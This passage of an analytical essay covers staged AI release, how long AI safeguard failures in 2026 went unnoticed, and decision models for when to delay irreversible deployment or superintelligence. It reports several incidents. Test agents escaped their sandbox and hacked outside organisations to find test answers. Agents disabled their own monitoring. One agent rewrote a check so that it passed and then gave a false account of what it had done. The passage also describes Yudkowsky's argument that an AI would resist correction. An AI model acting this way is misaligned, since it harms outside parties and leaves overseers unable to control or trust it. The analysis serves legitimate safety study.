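That figure assumes that a flawed system would fail at once, which may be far too pessimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suggest adding a limit on how high the failure rate could be if the main claim is false. An assessor might be 99% sure that a new aircraft has a failure rate of at most one in a billion, and certain that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000. The expected rate is then at most about one in 100,000. The laboratory could do the same, but it would have to justify the limit for conditions it has not yet observed.

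The best response to a short record is to make the change gradually. When regulators certify a new type of aircraft, they may have only about a thousand test flights as evidence, so they can't know that it will survive hundreds of millions. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that they need confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft will be flying. If those months go well, the longer record supports another six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

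In the laboratory's case, the worst-case expected rate after 1,000 clean runs is 40 per million, so the next 1,000 runs should produce at most 0.04 failures on average. If those runs are also clean, the worst-case rate roughly halves, and the laboratory can do another 2,000 runs at about the same total risk as the previous 1,000. If it went straight from 1,000 runs to a million, the expected number of failures could be as high as 40.

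Part of the record can also still apply after a small change to the system, but each change adds doubt. If each of 20 updates has an independent 5% chance of making the system more dangerous, the chance that none of them does is only 36%. A history of successful updates gives limited reassurance. If someone starts with no idea how often updates succeed and then sees ten out of ten go well, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods puts the chance that the next one succeeds at 11 in 12. They recommend gradual change where feasible, but warn that in some large programs a repair eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

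Before the final release, the laboratory could introduce most of the new conditions one at a time. It could let in outside users, then give the system more tools, then run more copies, while keeping the power to recall every copy. The record would then cover much of what the system will face after release. Giving up that power gradually is harder, because a single copy that nobody can recall may be able to make others.

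## How long have failures of AI safeguards gone unnoticed?

Being able to recall a system limits the damage from a flaw only if somebody notices the flaw. In 2026, the AI laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic published enough dates to show how long detection took in several cases, ranging from minutes to three months or more. In most of these cases, the safeguard had broken or staff had set it up wrongly. Only one comes close to the harder problem, where a safeguard works as intended but the danger lies outside its scope.

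### Five failures with dates

Each case involves two delays. The time to notice runs from the failure to the day the developer learned of it. The time to disclose runs from that day until the public learned of it.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks by themselves, in an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it did not know who was responsible.

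The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to its technical report, OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July. An alert about OpenAI's network had led it to stolen credentials, and Hugging Face recognised some of them.

That discovery led to two others. Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and believed this itself, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside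 firm that ran the test environment.

OpenAI also reviewed its older records, and by 12 August its security team had documented that an internal model had got into a Services Australia statistics website on 18 June. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails the government later released to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. The model had retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen any patient's records.

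The last two failures happened inside OpenAI in October. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that one coding agent turned off the alerts from a system that watches for misbehaving agents. Three days later, another agent removed monitoring from some code it was moving.

| Case | What the safeguard should have done | Failed | Developer learned (time to notice) | Who noticed first | Public learned (time to disclose) |
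|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI | Kept agents off the internet | 8 July | 20 July (12 days) | Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI (1 day) |
| Test environments, Anthropic | Kept models off the internet | From April | 24 July (12–16 weeks for the earliest) | Anthropic | 30 July (6 days) |
| Medicare website, OpenAI | Kept a research model to published data | 18 June | By 12 August (up to 55 days) | OpenAI | 24 September (43 days) |
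| Alerts turned off, OpenAI | Warned staff about misbehaving agents | 3 October | Same day | OpenAI | 20 October (17 days) |
| Monitoring removed, OpenAI | Watched for misbehaving agents | 6 October | Same day | OpenAI | 20 October (14 days) |

The time taken to notice a failure and the time taken to publish it vary separately. Anthropic took months to notice its earliest incident and then six days to publish it. OpenAI noticed the October failures within a day and published them at least two weeks later.

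In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited 29 days before telling the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Even so, OpenAI's email of 10 September said it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, while the later statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

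### Who has to notice?

The 12 days in the first row depend on what counts as OpenAI learning of the failure. The isolation had already failed in May. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, which grew into a message board. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet, and around then one team at OpenAI saw signs of both problems.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to the same kind of test and to the improvised message board, and advised that the run could continue. After the store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. They let the tests resume on 7 July.

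How long the flaw went unnoticed depends on who had to notice it. One team learned of it about two weeks after the first note, the staff on call after 46 days, and the people who could have stopped the tests after up to 69 days. The last figure matters most for a decision, because those people did not know about the flaw until then.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The monitoring tool successfully flagged the activity on 27 June, but the people who read the alert treated the activity as tolerable, a misjudgment that a faster alert would not have prevented. The Deepwater Horizon crew similarly explained away a pressure reading.

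### Did any of the safeguards work as intended?

None of the five failures in the table qualifies. OpenAI's isolated environment was meant to keep agents off the internet and failed to do so, so that safeguard broke. Anthropic and its partner had set up their isolated environment incorrectly. In the Medicare case, OpenAI ran an experimental model without the full set of safeguards in its public products. Safeguards that are off can't work as intended, so this case is also a set-up error.

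In October, the safeguards failed twice for an unusual reason, which was that the agents disabled them. Both failures could easily have gone unnoticed. In the first, the monitor kept running and recording the reasons for its warnings, but the warnings no longer reached the researcher. In the second, a test that should have confirmed that monitoring was present would now pass only if it was missing. The agent didn't mention in its report that the monitoring had been removed and, when asked, gave an answer that OpenAI calls false.

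OpenAI suggests that the two agents may have put the task first without understanding what the monitoring was for, and does not claim that either was trying to escape oversight. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes the company as saying it does not yet have "a satisfying explanation". OpenAI has also confirmed that several earlier deployments started with monitoring disabled.

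The case in which a safety measure came closest to working as intended has no exact dates. An OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour from the model that its standard pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI warns that evaluations designed for models that work over shorter periods may miss such behaviour. The evaluations had probably done what their designers wanted, but a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something the designers never considered.

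After the crash in July, OpenAI closed the routes to the internet that it knew the agents had used. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, so the repair seems to have worked. On 8 July agents got out by another route, which OpenAI had not discovered before restarting the tests. Whether this counts as a failed safeguard depends on which measure is meant, because the repair worked on the routes it covered but the isolation as a whole broke.

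### The failures that no list contains

A list of incidents can include only failures that somebody eventually noticed and made public, so it can't show how many remain unnoticed.

The share could be large. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion into its website. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything. Of the four organisations for which there is a record of whether they noticed, only Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own.

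Outsiders sometimes notice a failure first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, and independent researchers later described the activity in a report. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and without those names the researchers might have found it much harder to tell whose agents they were.

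Selection also makes the recorded times to notice too short, because failures that take longer to notice are more likely to be missing from the list. Suppose 100 failures occur evenly over a year, and half are noticed after one week and half after two years. At the end of the year, the list will contain about 49 failures, all noticed after one week, although the true average is about a year.

Several of the times in the table also share a cause. The Hugging Face attack prompted both Anthropic's search of its records and the OpenAI search that found the Medicare case, so the 12 to 16 weeks and the 55 days depend partly on when that attack happened. If it had come in December, and nothing else had prompted a search, both delays would have been about five months longer. They are therefore weak evidence of how well either company's routine checks would have worked.

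Routine checks can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If staff had read 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one break-in. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000.

More cases stay hidden because developers do not disclose them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour, sets out how the company will decide what to disclose, but the framework is voluntary. Public databases do not solve this problem because they can collect only what is already public. One entry in such a database, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), probably would not exist if Anthropic had not searched its own records and published the result.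 The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting, which would help with failures that developers know about and keep to themselves, but not with failures they haven't noticed.

A developer with no recorded incidents may thus be safe, or may not have looked for failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) similarly advises readers to treat the areas where it found few unsolved problems as underexplored rather than in good order.

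The best remedy is to search for failures without waiting for a complaint. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so the few cases with public dates are a small and probably unrepresentative sample even of those the company knows about.

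A search of this kind still finds mainly what the searchers have in mind. Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet, and its count of six does not cover other failures in the same 141,006 runs. OpenAI has also tried a less specific method, in which a model reads conversations and looks for signs in users' reactions that it failed to help them, including signs the users are unaware of. This might catch some of the slow bad advice in the laboratory example, but only if users react to the advice, and people who are pleased with bad advice may give no sign.

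### Were the failures caught in time?

These cases can also be read more favourably, because all of the failures in the table came to light while the developers could still act. OpenAI began shutting down the July tests within hours of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had locked away the family of models responsible for most of the attack, and it later paused some training. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI says it could identify the problems with the model built for long tasks and pause access because it had limited and monitored the deployment.

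Detection also seems to have become much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which a model in training reached the internet. OpenAI's expanded monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

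The improvement is probably real, but these figures overstate it. OpenAI used lessons from the July attack to improve its monitoring, so the replay is a weak test of how the system would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure. The September incident is better evidence because it was new, although it also involved a model reaching the internet.

Recent failures also seem to have been noticed quickly partly because those that take longer to notice have not yet come to light. If a safeguard failed on 3 October 2026 and the two delays were as long as in the Medicare case, the public would hear about it on 9 January 2027. July and October can't be compared fairly until reviewers have gone back over the autumn's records as thoroughly as the summer's. If they find few old failures there, the evidence that detection has become faster will be much stronger.

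Detecting a failure early limits the harm but doesn't always undo it. OpenAI's agents copied private data from Hugging Face and put some of it in a public dataset, and one of Anthropic's models gained access to several hundred rows of another organisation's data. But the developers could stop the models, because these ran on computers the developers controlled or could shut off.

The director's laboratory will lose that advantage when it releases its system for good. Suppose it plans to watch the system for 30 days and then give up the power to recall it. If a failure like the one on the Medicare website happened on the first day and took 55 days to notice, the laboratory would discover it 25 days after giving up that power. The staff would understand the flaw and could warn people about it, but they could no longer switch off every copy.

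## When is it worth waiting before a step that cannot be undone?

The laboratory planned to watch its system for 30 days before giving up the power to recall it. Even if it watched for a year, or for ten, there would still be some chance of an undiscovered flaw. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and wild land worked out when a delay like this is worthwhile. Their reasoning also applies to the laboratory and needs only a little arithmetic.

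### Why averages mislead

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities whose environmental costs nobody can yet predict, such as developing a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The two papers reached similar results. A planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will choose the irreversible option too often if better information may arrive before the choice has to be made. This holds even for a planner who has no aversion to risk and cares only about average results.

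Suppose that releasing the system brings a gain of 100 if the monitor is sound and a loss of 1,000 if it has an undiscovered flaw, and that the chance of a flaw is 5%. The expected value of releasing it now is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

The laboratory could also wait a year, at a cost of 5. If there is a flaw, the year's work will reveal it with probability *d*, and the director will then cancel the release.

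A director who thinks in averages will reason that the release is worth 45 today and will be worth 45 next year, so waiting just wastes 5. The mistake is to assume that the release will go ahead next year whatever the staff have found. In fact the laboratory would suffer the loss of 1,000 only if there was a flaw and the year's work missed it, so the expected value of waiting is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × 1,000 − 5 = 40 + 50*d*.

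Waiting is better if *d* is above 0.1. If the year has an even chance of revealing a flaw, waiting is worth 65.

Economists call 50*d* the quasi-option value of waiting, the part of its value that comes from being able to act on what one learns. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the idea against another economist, Freeman, who had denied that this value was always positive. They replied that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which here is 50*d* − 5 and can easily be negative. Arrow and Fisher had treated irreversibility as reducing the benefits of a step, which people should still weigh against its costs in the usual way, and had never claimed that irreversible steps are always wrong.

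Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit if the analysis is done correctly. A director who has compared 45 with 40 + 50*d* has already counted it, so adding a bonus for caution would count it twice. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) discusses a second measure, from research on business investment, which is the full value of the right to postpone. With *d* at 0.5, the quasi-option value is 25, but the right to postpone is worth only 20 because postponing loses 5.

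### Doubt that waiting can resolve

How good the year's work has to be depends on how likely a flaw is. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Chance of a flaw | Best choice without waiting | Expected value of that choice | Waiting is better if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 98.9 | (never) |
| 1% | Release | 89 | 0.50 |
| 5% | Release | 45 | 0.10 |
| 9% | Release | 1 | 0.06 |
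| 20% | Cancel | 0 | 0.63 |
| 50% | Cancel | 0 | 0.91 |

Waiting is easiest to justify when releasing and cancelling look about equally good, because a little information can then change the choice. At 0.1%, even a perfect search would save only 1 on average and would cost 5. At 20%, the release would lose 120 on average, so the director would cancel it without a further year's work. That work is worth paying for only if it is thorough enough that finding nothing would make the release worthwhile. The prospect of learning more can therefore also justify continuing a project that would otherwise be abandoned.

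*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) uses a mathematical model of animals and robots choosing between a known reward and an uncertain one. In the model, delay was often best when the two were hard to tell apart and waiting had little downside. Each further observation can improve the choice by less than the one before, and in some cases it is possible to calculate in advance when observing will stop being worthwhile.

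The same thing happens to the laboratory. If each year of work has an independent 30% chance of revealing any flaw that exists, four years without finding one lower the chance that the system is flawed from 5% to about 1.2%. The fourth year is barely worth its cost, but a fifth would be worth only 3.7 and would cost 5, so the director should release the system after four. Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because whatever hid a flaw in the first year will probably still hide it in the second.

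Now suppose that the only real danger is the slow bad advice, and that the staff spend the year planting more forbidden actions in the log. Then *d* is zero and waiting is worth 40. If the director is going to release the system anyway, it would be better to do so at once. Doubt justifies delay only if there is some prospect of resolving it, a point that OECD's *Quasi-option value* also makes.

That doesn't make the release a good idea. If there is a 20% chance of a flaw that waiting would never reveal, the release loses 120 on average whenever it happens, and the director should cancel it or change the measure. Suppose the staff could add a different safeguard for 15, such as a regular comparison between people who use the system and people who don't, lowering the chance of disaster from 5% to 2%. The release would then be worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 15, or 63. This is better than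 the original 45, even though the director still doesn't know whether the monitor has a flaw.

The director should also count only discoveries that would change the decision. In 2026, one team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet weeks before the people who could have stopped the tests found out. If the laboratory's staff have a 15% chance of finding a flaw but half of their findings never reach the director, *d* is only 0.075, and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

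### When the prospect of learning favours going ahead

The example so far assumes that nobody can do anything about a flaw after release. If someone can, learning about the flaw is useful whether we release now or wait. Suppose that a flaw is as likely to come to light after release as during a year of waiting, and that a quick repair would then limit the loss to 200. Releasing the system now is then worth 45 + 40*d*, and waiting is still worth 40 + 50*d*. Waiting is better only if *d* is above 0.5, five times the earlier threshold. If the repair could limit the loss to 100, waiting would never be better.

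The prospect of learning favours caution when information is worth more to someone who has kept their options open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general mathematical condition sufficient to determine whether that prospect calls for more caution or less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that, more often than economists had recognised, this condition applies and the prospect of learning favours caution. There are exceptions, such as when people strongly dislike changes in their consumption from one period to the next.

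Deciding how much of something to do is harder to analyse than deciding whether to release a system or hold it back. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, considered a good that people consume now and that may do damage later, while science gradually reveals how serious the damage is. People who will know more later can also adapt later, which gives them less reason to hold back now. In this model, the prospect of better science therefore makes people consume less now only if their "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future becomes more uncertain, is more than twice as great as their risk aversion. With the utility functions that economists use most, this requires a relative risk aversion below 1, and many economists assume a higher figure.

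Gollier and Treich warn that the advice to preserve more flexibility whenever uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis. This is a fair criticism of the general rule, and it matters for decisions such as how much to spend on precautions each year. It is a much weaker objection to the original result about all-or-nothing steps. If the laboratory releases a system that nobody can recall or repair, later discoveries about it will be of little use.

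### What waiting can lose

The example assumes that waiting is safe and loses little. Even a perfect search would save only 50 on average, so no search could justify a delay that loses more than that. If the system would help to cure a disease, the deaths during the delay might well be a greater loss, and they cannot be undone either.

Someone else may also make the choice while the director waits. Suppose the year's delay adds a 2% chance that a less careful rival will release a flawed system and cause the loss of 1,000. This adds roughly 20 to the expected loss from waiting, so *d* now has to be above 0.5 instead of 0.1. Arrow and Fisher's result applies to a choice between one option that closes off the future and another that leaves it open. If both options close something off, the director can't decide by asking which is irreversible and has to compare estimates of the two losses.

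*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, makes a related point. The option that people keep by waiting often shrinks, because delay can gradually reduce the benefits of acting or miss the best opportunity altogether. According to the post, delay can be better only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial. The second possibility is easy to overlook. If another laboratory is about to publish a much better way of recalling released systems, it may be worth waiting for even if nobody learns anything more about the monitor. (How many years of delay such considerations might justify is a separate question, which needs estimates of how fast safety research improves.)

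### Flaws that show only when someone proceeds

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. Freeman, like the economists Miller and Lad, pointed out that it sometimes arrives only if someone takes the step. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for taking at least part of it. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell.

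They doubt this is the usual situation, though. Someone who wants to know whether a forest's plants have medical uses doesn't have to cut any of the forest down, and would do better to pay biologists to study the plants. In most of the decisions they have in mind, the uncertainty is about what development would destroy, and research can reduce that uncertainty while the land stays as it is. Which situation applies depends on the facts of each case.

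How large a step is needed also matters. Freeman assumed that any development, however little, reveals everything. If so, people need only take the smallest possible step. But Fisher and Hanemann note that if each further step reveals a little more, an intermediate amount of development may be best.

The laboratory has a similar choice. Slow bad advice probably won't show up in a year of tests without real users, so suppose that *d* is 0.05 for idle waiting. That makes waiting worth 42.5, which is less than the 45 from immediate release. Now suppose the laboratory spends the year running the system for 1% of its intended users, on computers it controls. A flaw would do one hundredth of the damage, and the staff would have a 60% chance of noticing it before the full release. Ignoring the small benefit to those users, the expected value is

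0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1,000) − 5 ≈ 70.

The trial is far better than either waiting or releasing the system at once. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robots and animals, which often do best by moving somewhere with a clearer view before they choose.

A trial can also teach an organisation skills that it could not get by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can adopt an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait to see how the technology develops. The pilot earns no immediate profit, but it improves the company's ability to use whatever system it eventually adopts. Running a pilot is better than waiting exactly when that improvement is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone is not enough reason to run one. Tewari is an investor, and the worst outcome in the model is a wasted investment, not a catastrophe. Still,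 a laboratory that has practised recalling its system from a few thousand users will probably be better at recalling it from millions.

All this assumes that a small trial can do only a little harm. If one copy could escape and spread, a flaw would cause the full loss of 1,000 even in a trial with 1% of users. The trial would then be worth 40, which is less than immediate release, because it would delay release by a year without reducing the danger.

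### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, believe this is the situation with superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at almost every mental task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the development of such a system into the time before it could defeat humanity and the time after. Its developers can study it, correct it and switch it off before that point but not after, because a system with the wrong aims would then successfully resist correction.

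Developers can therefore test their methods only on systems that are too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky calls the first use on such a system the "first critical try". Engineers have usually made dangerous technology safe by studying what went wrong and building a better version. If a superintelligence goes wrong, nobody will be left to build the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't bring back for repair after launch.

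The argument holds even if everyone is careful. A weak system may behave well partly because it could not get away with behaving badly, and that reason disappears once it is strong enough. In the example's terms, *d* is close to zero for the flaws that matter most, however long the testing lasts. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the chance of such a flaw is far higher than 5%. They therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence rather than a longer period of testing.

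In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of the argument. He accepts that there will be a first critical try and that it has to succeed. But he denies that people can't learn from experiments and failures before then, and thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, see which remedies work, and measure how well they understand what happens inside existing systems. On this view, much of the work is ordinary research and development.

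Christiano also concedes that failures in weak systems are survivable and that people can disagree about which of them resemble the real danger, so nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before going on. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

Much of the disagreement is about how much the first AI system that nobody can correct will differ from the last one that people can correct. Most of what researchers learn from one system will probably apply to the next if AI improves in small steps, but much less will apply if ability jumps suddenly or if systems behave differently once they have a chance of successfully resisting correction. Predicting behaviour in one setting from a clean record in another is difficult for the same reason.

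Recent experience gives some support to each side. OpenAI's standard evaluations missed some of its long-running model's behaviour, which suggests that even a modest change can bring out new flaws. But the company noticed the behaviour in time to pause access, so it learned from a failure it could survive. Neither observation shows what would happen with a system that could prevent people from pausing it.

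Even if Christiano is right that weaker systems can teach most of the lessons, the remaining risk may still be too high to go ahead. Suppose again that the chance of a flaw is 5%, and that work on weaker systems would reveal nine flaws out of ten. If it reveals none, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.5%. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the possible loss is less than 190 times the possible gain. In the laboratory example the loss is ten times the gain, so the director could go ahead. But many people would say that human extinction is more than 190 times as bad as a successful release is good.

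If the loss were 10,000 times the gain, the director would have to cancel the release unless more could be learned first. Another year of work at a cost of 5 would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 98% chance of revealing any remaining flaw. Research on weaker systems might conceivably be that reliable at finding the flaws they share with a superintelligence. But it could not reach 98% overall if even a few per cent of the remaining risk came from flaws that appear only once a system can defeat the people overseeing it.

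## How long a delay do models of superintelligence timing recommend?

The last section compared going ahead now with waiting one more year. Choosing how many years to wait also requires estimating how fast further work reduces the danger and how much people lose with each year of delay. A few philosophers and economists have modeled this choice for superintelligence. Their results depend heavily on the assumptions. In one set of models, the best choice ranges from launching at once to waiting for centuries or never launching.

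### An operation on a dying patient

These models come from the philosopher Bostrom's (2026) *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which some writers use. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with the right aims might cure most of the diseases that kill them.

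His first model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

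(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This threshold depends mostly on the assumption that a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them only 60 years, compared with 40 without a launch, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

In one copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. The online copy has the same version number but uses "becomes plausible" instead. The weaker wording is better, because nobody knows whether even a well-behaved superintelligence could stop people from ageing.

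### Waiting for the risk to fall

The patient might also postpone the operation until surgeons have a safer method. In Bostrom's second model, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. If the launch comes after *t* years, life expectancy is

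(1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date, and rearranging Bostrom's solution turns it into a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

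(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Without safety progress, *r* is zero and the rule again gives 97%. The table shows the limit for other rates of progress, alongside the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Delay if it starts at 5% | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
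| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The models recommend short delays when safety research progresses very fast or very slowly, and the longest delays when its speed is in between. Fast research soon makes the risk small, so a long wait is unnecessary. If research is slow, most people now alive will die before it reduces the risk much, so they do better to accept the risk early.

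A short delay can therefore be the best choice in this model even when the risk is very high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Bostrom then adds three complications in turn. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the basic delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years when each future year counts for 3% less than the one before, falls to 6.7 when life after a successful launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 when people are also averse to risk. Bostrom is right to conclude here that such changes don't overturn the basic result.

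When progress is slower, the differences between the four versions matter a great deal. If the same risk falls by only 1% a year, the versions give delays of zero, 29, zero and 4.4 years. Learning more about AI might show how good life after a launch would be, but it would not settle which version is right, because the versions also differ in how people value their own future. Bostrom mentions a similar sensitivity in a model by Jones (2024), where how long it is best to run a dangerous but profitable AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

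### Fast to the capability, slow to use it

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then test the system itself under controlled conditions, instead of studying only weaker ones, and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easier problems.

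In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. A risk that starts at 50% falls to about 39% when the capability arrives, 27% after the first four months and 20% a year later. The best pause is 1.3 years, so the launch comes when the yearly rate drops from 25% to 5%.

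If developers could also speed up the first stage, the best plan in this scenario would be to build the system immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would then carry a risk of about 26% instead of 20%, but it would come five years earlier.

This strategy is dangerous if the pause never happens. Developers who hurried to the capability and then launched at once would run a 50% risk, compared with 39% if they had taken the full five years. Rivals could easily prevent the pause. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so nobody could pause alone for 1.3 years without losing the lead.

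The model also places all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch and none in the period when staff study the finished system, which assumes they can contain it. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026, and a superintelligence would presumably be harder to contain. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, switching on such a system for study is already the first critical try, so there would be no safe period in which to collect the windfall.

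The best pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If systems just short of superintelligence doubled the death rate by making the world more dangerous, the best pause in this scenario would fall from about nine months to four for a starting risk of 20%. If medicine instead cut the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. People who want more time for safety research would therefore have a reason to support research on ageing.

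### Letting test results decide the date

In the last of these models, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Staff run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test. The developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance.

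In the five-year scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better on average in both scenarios because most of the delay goes to the systems that need it. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

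These tests are weak, as Bostrom acknowledges. A system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes them. But the tests are better than real ones in one respect, because every danger has some chance of showing up, unlike the slow bad advice in the laboratory example. If the model included dangers that tests can't reveal, a series of passes would be weaker evidence of safety.

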